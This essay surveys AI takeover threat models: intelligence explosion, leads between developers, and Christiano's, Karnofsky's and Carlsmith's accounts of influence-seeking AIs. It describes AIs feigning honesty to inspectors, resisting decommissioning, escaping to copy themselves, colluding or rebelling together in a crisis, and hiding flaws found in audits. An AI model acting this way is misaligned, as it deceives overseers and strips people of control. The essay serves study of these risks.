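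*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines an intelligence explosion that would compress years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. According to the paper, early evidence shows that software improvements alone could produce such an explosion.

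As in Bostrom's equation, the outcome depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, express this as one number, usually written *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and twice as efficient software means twice as much research, then at an *r* of 1 each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. At 1.2 each takes about 11% less time than the one before, and at 0.8 about 19% more. A fairly small difference in *r* can therefore decide whether progress explodes or slows down, and past data on software progress are too noisy to measure *r* precisely. The data also come from a period when computing power for experiments was growing quickly, and it might not grow as quickly during a short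 explosion.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. If a project kept a three-month lead throughout, that lead would be worth nine months of ordinary progress in the first case and two and a half years in the second. Nine months sounds like an ordinary commercial advantage, but two and a half years might be decisive if the leader could turn it into physical power in time.

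Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. At the scenario's turning point, the leading American company's AIs are making algorithmic progress about fifty times faster than humans would alone, and its Chinese rival is about two months behind. At that rate, two months of work equals more than eight years of human algorithmic research. The scenario illustrates how a small lead could become alarming, but it isn't evidence that research will speed up fifty times. The fifty-fold speedup also doesn't apply to building chips or power stations.

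Even after a very steep intelligence explosion, the follower could catch up. If both projects are on the same path and software eventually reaches a limit, the follower reaches it two or three months after the leader. The leader would therefore dominate for no longer than those two or three months, unless it used them to stop the follower or to gain something the follower couldn't copy, such as most of the world's computing power.

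### How far apart developers are now

The leading companies are close together, at least in the models they release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's scored 166. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend predicted. They noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that this score was only one data point.

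OpenAI replied with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as the top two on Epoch's index, and reports that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. Anthropic still led on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of tests. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, two points ahead of Google's best model.

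Comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough way to convert index points into time. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate, the three-point gap between Google and the leaders in October equals about six weeks, and Anthropic's five-point jump in November equals about ten weeks.

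*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag directly by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Part of such a lag depends on when models are released. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grew by a day each day after that.

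The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months when it tested a slightly earlier model. It had measured six to ten months for previous open-weight models, so open-weight models seem to be catching up in cybersecurity.

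A lead of a few months also does little to stop other people from getting a dangerous ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Barry tested, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, without human help and for about $1,000 per version. By the time anyone can download a model with such an ability, the leader usually has more advanced ones, and defenders have to deal with both.

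These lags of 93 days (about 0.25 years) and 177 days (about 0.48 years) are around the bottom of the range in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument. But his figure of 0.3 years assumed progress a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Without roughly that much acceleration, a lead of a few months is far from a DSA. The released models therefore seem to fit the distributed scenario much better than the single-system one.

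Computing power is distributed much less evenly than test scores. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. If developers in both countries had the same ideas and devoted the same share of their machines to running AI researchers, the American developers could run about seven times as many. This supports Christiano's distinction between states and companies. Several competing firms share the American capacity, so a single firm would have the sevenfold advantage only if it merged with the others or the government put it in charge of them.

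### Models nobody outside can measure

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and there is good reason to think they did. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. She spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

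The gap between these two companies could therefore be larger or smaller than their public scores suggest. One might be six months ahead internally while its released products are level with its competitors'. Mathematical proofs give some evidence of what the private models can do, but a company chooses which results to announce and when. The gap between each company and the public is probably wider than the open-weight lags suggest, because those lags are measured from released models.

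Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use because the models are so hard to control. Doing so would resemble Kokotajlo's picture of leading projects going quiet, although the motive would be safety. Customers would have fewer dangerous systems to misuse, but rivals and governments would find it harder to tell whether one project was pulling ahead. The developer might also be the only one able to notice that its model was seeking power.

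### Whether rivals would let a lead stand

Other countries would have strong reasons to interfere if they believed a lead was becoming decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bases a theory of deterrence on this. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to stop it, because it can expect the rival either to control the superintelligence and dominate everyone, or to lose control of it and endanger everyone. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. If every government expects this response, none should risk a sudden bid for dominance.

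For people worried about a misaligned AI, the proposal has an advantage over nuclear deterrence because foreign sabotage could stop a dangerous project even if its developer had noticed nothing wrong, or had noticed a problem and carried on.

Sabotage works only if someone sees the lead in time. A training breakthrough is harder to detect than a missile launch, because from outside it may look like another month of heavy electricity use. If AI is making research ten times faster and a rival's intelligence service needs six weeks to confirm this, the leader gains more than a year of ordinary progress in the meantime. Governments would be tempted to act early on weak evidence, which could start a war over a project that was never close to superintelligence. Even successful sabotage would only delay a project if its researchers kept their ideas and could move to other machines. The threat of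 sabotage is credible while progress depends on large data centres, which are easy to find and hard to defend. It would be less credible if more efficient software let a project continue on smaller, scattered sites.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman draw a different lesson from the same danger in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race against China to superintelligence, in a project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, also make that race self-defeating. If the winner would gain a DSA, as supporters of racing usually claim, and China knows this, then China has strong reason to prevent an American victory, by force if necessary. They add that a race would leave less time to make the AI controllable, and that a successful project would give a small group enough power to threaten democracy at home.

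They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. An agreement with reliable inspections could raise that probability enough to prevent the race.

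The argument works only for a government that accepts those payoffs. A government that expects to win safely before its rival can react may value racing alone at 5, and then restraint is never the better choice. Another may think AI is merely very useful. It then has less reason to fear a preventive attack or losing control, and it will keep building for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a secret, safe and quick victory is implausible when rivals are only months apart. But a government with access to its companies' unreleased models might believe that its lead is much longer. Inspectors would have to see those models before a rival could trust any promise to stop.

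## How many AIs could win together when none could win alone

If the leading developers stay only a few months apart, perhaps no single AI will be able to take over alone, but humans could still lose to many AIs at once. In *What failure looks like*, an early account of how this could happen, Christiano (2019) called the sudden takeover by one malicious system a "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe. He thought a real failure would probably begin after companies, police forces and armies had already put AI to work.

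In the first of the essay's two parts, people slowly lose influence over events without any AI revolting. In the second, AIs that want influence spread through the economy until a crisis gives them a reason to stop cooperating.

### How influence-seeking AIs could spread

Training searches over a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A model that seeks influence will also score well, because doing its task well is a good way to get deployed.

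Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce models that seek influence. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal a developer intends is a narrow target, so training might find influence-seekers more often. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the right behaviour while it is still too unsophisticated to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, as the model gets smarter, making it seek influence slightly more could raise its score just as much as correcting its understanding of the goal. He concludes that influence-seeking could very plausibly appear by default, and might appear even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

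AIs that seek influence are hard to remove once they exist. If a company gives more responsibility to the AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for influence-seeking AIs to gain influence. Catching them depends on knowing something they don't. When AIs can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors will have to be AIs too, and the same training could have made some of the inspectors seek influence.

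At first the influence-seekers would mostly be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly. Christiano's examples are an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to decommission it. People would generally understand the danger, but fixing it might be expensive, and they might wait for a clear warning shot. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

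Humans might also find it hard to follow what was happening. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes very many AIs that think very quickly and have seen far more data about their fields than any person has. People often have to understand a field well to deploy an AI in it, but AI may take over deployment too.

Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once. Past that point, an influence-seeking AI may gain more by positioning itself for the aftermath than by continuing to behave. He expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave in response, worsening the crisis and pushing more systems into conditions they never met in training. Frightened people would also make mistakes.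 Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one would leave behind many powerful systems that humans probably could not get rid of. Humans could also lose control quietly, for instance if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

Some readers took "influence" to mean persuasion and concluded that the scenario involved no force. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. He still expected humans to lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because humans could lose in easier ways than a straightforward war.

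### How large the AI side could be

Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees suggested that competition among AIs could leave humans with no power. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. The first condition could arise without any coordination, because developers who use similar methods may all run into the same unsolved problem.

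A second chimpanzee example in his 2021 report suggests how the other condition might come about. Scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward useful work with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design a vaccine during a pandemic or plan a winning election campaign. Somebody will want to use them even if the risk is well known, and rivals who refuse will lose elections and market share. As people use them for more things, the chimpanzees get more opportunities to seek power.

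In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many AIs humans might face. He wanted to argue that AIs no cleverer than capable people could still defeat everyone if they coordinated. His estimate relies on training a model taking vastly more computation than running it. Drawing on a forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and need 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is about 300 million years, or some 300 million copies for a year.

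That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research that lets each computer run more copies. Karnofsky thought there might soon be billions of them.

Karnofsky's figure is very rough. If a copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be 30 million of them, which would still be a very large workforce. One reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky answered that such an obviously valuable system would attract at least as much money again, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. Another reader suggested that an AI that keeps improving itself might repeatedly need a large share of its training cost, which would also reduce the number of copies.

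A more serious problem is that the AIs add up to one force only if they are on the same side. To the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance each other, Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is true if the AIs coordinate against humans, but he assumes that they do and leaves the reasons for later. A reader objected that if AIs pursue their goals to extremes, even a very small difference between those goals might end their cooperation. Karnofsky agreed that the answer wasn't clear, but thought there was at least a reasonably high chance that AIs built by very similar methods would share many goals or would find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

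The AIs would also need somewhere to run, because as long as humans own all the servers, they could respond to an open revolt by switching them off. Karnofsky therefore imagines the AIs acquiring a "headquarters", property where they can safely operate computers and build equipment. Human allies might rent it in their own names in return for money or a promise of good treatment later. The AIs might also use a company's servers while pretending to work for the company.

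Christiano now also stresses that AIs could have human allies. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI could recruit people or set those with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI revolt or a government abusing its power.

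Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily make people safer. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If computers are plentiful and few AIs are using them, an AI that escapes has little competition for machines and can quickly copy itself into a large population.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Karnofsky's argument combines two questions, whether the AIs would be strong enough together and whether they could act together. Carlsmith separates them in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, which examines the claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" because nobody would be able to learn from a failure. He links this try to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). From then on, AIs could take over, so people are safe only if the AIs choose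 not to.

| Kind of DSA | Definition | What disaster requires | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the help of other AI agents | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI, which he thinks people should aim for |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to work together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, since people will probably use AIs to restrain other AIs. Relying on them less, or preventing them from coordinating, could avoid or delay it |
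| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought it within a relatively short period, even without working together | All of them choose to seek power within that period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought it within a relatively long period, even without working together | All of them choose to seek power within that longer period | Easier to avoid than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

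A unilateral DSA is a coordination DSA with only one member. Carlsmith names it separately because the measures that can prevent it differ from those that can prevent other coordination DSAs, and they may create a coordination DSA.

### Using some AIs to restrain another

Suppose people build a very powerful agent, A. Their own efforts and ordinary tools can't stop it from taking over, so they use three other powerful agents, B, C and D, to restrain it. B might defend computers against A's hacking, C might check work by A that no human understands, and D might run a military that can match A's. As long as B, C and D do their jobs, A has no unilateral DSA. But since people can't stop A without help, they couldn't stop all four agents working together. If the four can coordinate, they have a coordination DSA.

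Suppose each party's strength is a single number, allies add their strengths together, and the stronger side wins. Humans and their tools have a strength of 40, A has 50, and B, C and D have 20 each. A would beat the humans if they had no help, but loses by 50 to 100 when the other three agents help them. If all four agents revolt, they win by 110 to 40. A can also win with just B and C, by 90 to 60 against D and the humans.

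The other agents don't have to fight for A, either. If B, C and D stop defending humans, A wins 50 to 40. Carlsmith's definition presumably counts this as cooperation, but it is much easier than planning a joint attack, because an agent can stand aside just by doing its job badly.

Carlsmith thinks people will probably reach the stage where only AI agents can restrain A if development continues unabated, but he names several things that could prevent it. Some of the security and oversight work could be done by AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own, or by conventional tools if people can verify that they work as intended. Humans can contribute too, perhaps eventually with enhanced abilities. In some fields, defence may also be easier than attack. If an attacker in the example needed three times the defenders' strength, humans could hold off A alone, and even all four agents together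 would fall short, because their combined strength of 110 is less than three times the defenders' 40.

AIs that are strong enough to win together may still be unable to coordinate. For example, B, C and D might have no way to communicate with A that humans can't monitor. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat more capable than humans, and that researchers have neglected it. He expects preventing coordination to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents, especially if they interact in settings people don't understand. Overall, he thinks some set of AIs will probably end up with a coordination DSA if development continues unabated.

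One reader thought this kind of reasoning was too abstract to trust. The reader argued that people decades ago would have been alarmed to learn that everyone would rely on a phone AI for directions, yet nobody now worries that phone assistants will conspire to misdirect everyone. The reply was that those assistants can't coordinate in any threatening way. By the time AIs can, people may understand them well enough not to worry, but this depends on unfinished research.

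Carlsmith also points out that some groups of humans might already be able to take over the world if all their members worked together, although no person could do it alone. He asks how much of people's confidence that this won't happen comes from those humans' good values, how much comes from other things, and whether those other things would also restrain AIs.

### Seeking power without a common plan

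Correlation DSAs cover cases where the AIs have no agreement with each other. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country. Later an unrelated AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. The two might fight each other for machines. If such escapes happen often enough and people can't keep up with them, humans still lose power.

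Timing matters because people need time to deal with each escape. Suppose each one takes two months and people can handle three at once. If twelve AIs escape at regular intervals over a year, people will be dealing with about two at any time, which they can manage. If all twelve escape within a month, people will be overwhelmed. If people could never recover from that, the AIs would have a short-term correlation DSA but not a long-term one. A long-term one would mean that even escapes spread over the year would overwhelm people, which is why Carlsmith considers it more worrying if it exists, although it is easier to prevent.

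He thinks it highly unlikely that many AIs would independently choose the same moment. It is easier to imagine them choosing the same month, because one event can change the incentives of many AIs at once. A war might give all of them a better chance of success, much as in Christiano's account. One AI's attempt might cause such a crisis, and it might also worry other misaligned AIs if they expect people to tighten controls after catching the first one. A reader added that practically any public event could serve as a signal if enough AIs were waiting for one.

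In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, one reader doubted that this danger was very great. The reader argued that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied by citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong coordination. This reader thought most leaders today don't attempt coups because they would gain little beyond the power they already have. If so, the danger from AIs depends largely on whether they could gain much more in a crisis than by continuing to cooperate.

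### What counts as one AI

Whether a DSA is unilateral or a coordination DSA depends on how one counts agents, which is difficult when a developer can run a million copies of a model. Carlsmith counts AI instances as a single agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world, described without reference to any particular instance, and share a lineage, meaning they come from the same causal history. Such an agent can include copies of the same model, updated versions that keep its goals, and new AIs that it trains to have those goals.

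He explains the first condition with human clones. If you are selfish, you and your clone are different agents because each of you wants good things for yourself, but if you are altruistic, you both want the same things for the world and count as one agent. A million copies of a model could therefore be one agent or a million, depending on what the model cares about. The developer may be unable to tell which, since the model could behave well in training either way.

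*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario that Christiano described in November 2026. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and escapes, and billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. If the copies all want the same outcome for the world, this is a takeover by one agent, although it would look like an invasion by billions. If each copy wants to preserve itself or complete its own task, they need to coordinate. Even copies with identical goals might find it hard to act together if humans kept them on separate machines and watched their messages.

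Similar models from two laboratories count as two agents, even if they have exactly the same goals, because they don't share a lineage. Carlsmith compares them to two friends who have the same altruistic values but are still different people. Together, the models could have a coordination DSA but not a unilateral one. They would have little to disagree about, though each would still have to find out that the other shared its goals.

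Counting developers or countries can overstate how many independent AIs there are, because models can be stolen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that very powerful AI systems could well leak or be stolen if a developer held them back for safety reasons. If a rival government stole a model and ran it unchanged, the copies in both countries would share a lineage. If they also had the same goals for the world, the rule would count them as one agent, even though each government believed it had an AI to use against the other.

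Carlsmith's rule has more trouble with a rebellion that other AIs join. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10, continuing to do its job at 4, and getting caught at 0. It will rebel only if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. Alone it might have a 5% chance, so it behaves. If it sees a revolt already under way, it may put the chance at 50% and join. Thousands of AIs with these values could all behave perfectly for years and then rebel on the same day without having exchanged a message. Carlsmith says such a case blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers, but treats it as closer to uncoordinated because the AIs need no contact beforehand. Karnofsky compares a similar case to civil wars, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks but start fighting quickly when they see a chance to win together. Monitoring the AIs' messages would give no warning of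 a revolt like this, because the AIs would not have discussed it beforehand.

### Why there may be no first moment

All four definitions depend on what AIs "could" do, as if that had a clear answer, but Carlsmith acknowledges that an attempt succeeds only with some probability. Developers may build a series of systems, each somewhat more likely than the last to succeed if it tried, without any of them being the first to have a DSA. A reader asked whether the threshold should be 50%, 90% or 99%, and suggested dropping the phrase "first critical try" but keeping "decisive strategic advantage". But the same question applies to a DSA, since "could take over" also needs a threshold.

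An AI's threshold for rebelling may be quite different from the one people have in mind. The AI in the last example would rebel with a chance of success just over 40%, so most such attempts would fail and people could learn from them. An AI that was more satisfied with its job might wait until it was nearly certain to win. An AI might also misjudge its chances. As the same reader pointed out, one that underestimated itself could pass up its first real opportunity and rebel later, after its developer had come to trust it.

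A second reader questioned whether the point of no return has to be a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). People might make misaligned AIs essential to the world economy and realise only years later that they can't undo it. The critical mistake would then be the original decision to depend on them, even if no set of AIs could have taken over at the time.

### Why many AIs need not mean less risk

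Christiano has become much more worried since he wrote *What failure looks like*. In the 2019 discussion, he said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is an expected loss of humanity's potential, so it isn't directly comparable with a probability of takeover.

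In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He considers a takeover something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development and reduce the risk, but thinks it would remain exceptionally high even then. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. This definition doesn't require the systems to be a single agent or to share a plan.

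Christiano gave Patel an estimate closer to 10% than to 1% for the next year alone, while Carlsmith's 2022 figure of more than 10% covered the whole period to 2070. Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He did much to popularise the distributed scenario, and his estimate is now higher than those of many people who worry about a single system.

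His recent estimates, though, depend heavily on a rapid intelligence explosion, so they are not purely forecasts about a world of many rivals. Christiano already acknowledged in the 2019 essay that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the "stereotyped" catastrophe, because there would be less time to deploy AI widely. He thought the basic problems would be the same in that case but would arise among the AIs inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

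## Whether rival AIs would protect humans from a misaligned one

A misaligned AI that tried to take over would have to deal with every other capable AI as well as humans. Aschenbrenner hoped that such rivals would restrain each other, as companies and states do. This would protect humans only if enough of the rivals opposed the takeover and were strong and quick enough to stop it.

### How many of them must be aligned

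The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that a world with many superintelligences is probably safer than a world with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humans could keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers hold this view tentatively, partly because a long war between AIs could kill humans even if no AI was trying to.

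Whether a tenth is enough depends on how many aligned AIs humans need. As an illustration, suppose there are ten AIs, each aligned with probability *p* independently of the others, and humans are safe if at least three are aligned. The chance of safety is one minus the chance that zero, one or two are aligned:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> − 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> − 45*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>

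| Chance that each AI is aligned | Safety with one AI | Safety with ten independent AIs | Safety with ten perfectly correlated AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 61.7% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.0% | 10% |

Ten independent AIs are much safer than one when *p*, the chance that each is aligned, is 50%, but slightly more dangerous at the 10% that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use. The break-even point is about 13%. Their conclusion still holds at 10% if humans need fewer allies. With ten AIs, the chance of safety is 65% if humans need one aligned AI and 26% if they need two.

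Having more AIs makes the result more certain but not necessarily better. If each of a thousand AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, about a hundred will be. Humans are then almost certainly safe if they need fifty aligned AIs to protect them, but almost certainly not if they need three hundred.

With perfect correlation, either all ten AIs are aligned or none is, so ten are as safe as one. Since developers use similar methods, the real figure presumably lies between the last two columns. For instance, if there is a 50% chance that a single shared cause decides the outcome for all ten, safety at *p* = 50% falls from 94.5% to about 72%.

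The calculation also treats all the AIs as equally strong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints on aligned systems make them slightly less capable. In that case three aligned AIs might be too weak to stop the other seven.

### Whether they could defend themselves in time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask when more than one AI would survive. In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful immediately prepares an attack on its potential rivals, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it reaches the same stage. The first AI wins if:

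attack time < lag + defence time

The length of takeoff cancels out because both AIs have to go through it. Suppose the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the second is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, so both AIs survive. If the attack takes 6 days to prepare and the second AI is 60 days behind, the second AI loses before it can start on a defence.

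A short lead can therefore be decisive if attacks are quick. In October, Google's best public model was about six weeks behind the leaders. In this model of attack and defence, a lead of that size would be decisive if preparing an attack took a month, but not if it took a year and a defence took a few weeks.

The first AI might also decide not to attack, because it might not know whether it was ahead, and a failed attack could lose it valuable trade or provoke retaliation. With more rivals, it would have to win more contests and have more reason to spend its effort on defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker and keeping AIs unsure of their rank. They are less confident about increasing the number of developers, which would shorten the lags but make it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and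 disable them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model describes how AIs might survive each other, not whether humans would survive. They think a conflict between AIs and humans would be more like an ordinary war, which the model doesn't fit. They also assume that the AIs never settle their differences by bargaining. If the AIs can bargain, several may survive and humans may still lose.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

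In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that killing everyone would be so easy. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

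Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests that prompt infected people to isolate by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so with these measures each case would cause about 0.8 new ones and the outbreak would die out. This calculation assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures and that none of them makes another less useful. An engineered disease could also be worse than measles. But Buterin thinks incomplete protection could still help, because a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

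His argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need defences. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI, running on their own devices, that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. This AI could help even if it were somewhat less capable than the manipulator.

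Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, answers him point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare defences against any particular attack. But no such company exists in the scenario, because the leading developers have bought, merged with or outcompeted their rivals, and the remaining AIs are all misaligned. People would have to ask these AIs to design the filters and personal advisers, and the AIs could run impressive safety projects while leaving out only the ones that would stop them.

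Davidson, the Forethought researcher, thought people might notice if an AI withheld good ideas for defensive projects. A developer could ask its AI for the fifty most promising projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the developer could train against it. Kokotajlo replied that reasonable people often disagree about priorities, so an odd list would rarely convince enough people that the AI was hostile. Davidson admitted that a developer would probably not make this much effort.

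They also disagreed about how large a lead would be too large. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over would take years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this is a disagreement about attack time.

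Kokotajlo shows that Buterin's argument needs at least one strong AI on the human side, but he doesn't show that there won't be one. Both reject the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned, and both think that opposing open-weight models has become riskier. Buterin wants technology to spread so that no one gets far ahead, while Kokotajlo would rather have countries regulate AI development together because he thinks attack generally beats defence when AI is involved.

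### Finding flaws and fixing them

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected on more practical grounds that people often fail to build a defence even when they could. If defensive AI keeps up with destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions other AIs have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand?

A hypothetical example from software security shows how he and Buterin could both be partly right. Suppose researchers use AI to audit a programming language that most websites depend on and find two critical flaws. They report the flaws privately, and the language's developers release fixes before anyone attacks a real site.

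That is roughly what Buterin hopes for. But once a flaw is found and a fix written, the owners of a huge number of websites still have to install the fix. Until they do, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix, as the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Cautious owners might have to take their sites offline in the meantime. The good outcome also depends on honest auditors, because a misaligned AI that found such a flaw during an audit could keep it secret and use it later.

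Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. Defenders get most of the benefit of their investment only when they have found nearly every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the defenders have already fixed 90, the attacker has about a 67% chance of having found one that still works. If they have fixed 99, the chance is 10%.

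Buterin expects that developers will eventually use highly capable AI to find every flaw in a program before releasing it, or to prove mathematically that it has none, at least for software that people's lives depend on. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than most expert opinion. He also accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker would find many flaws in the short term, so his argument again depends on nobody getting far ahead in AI.

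### Keeping AIs from colluding

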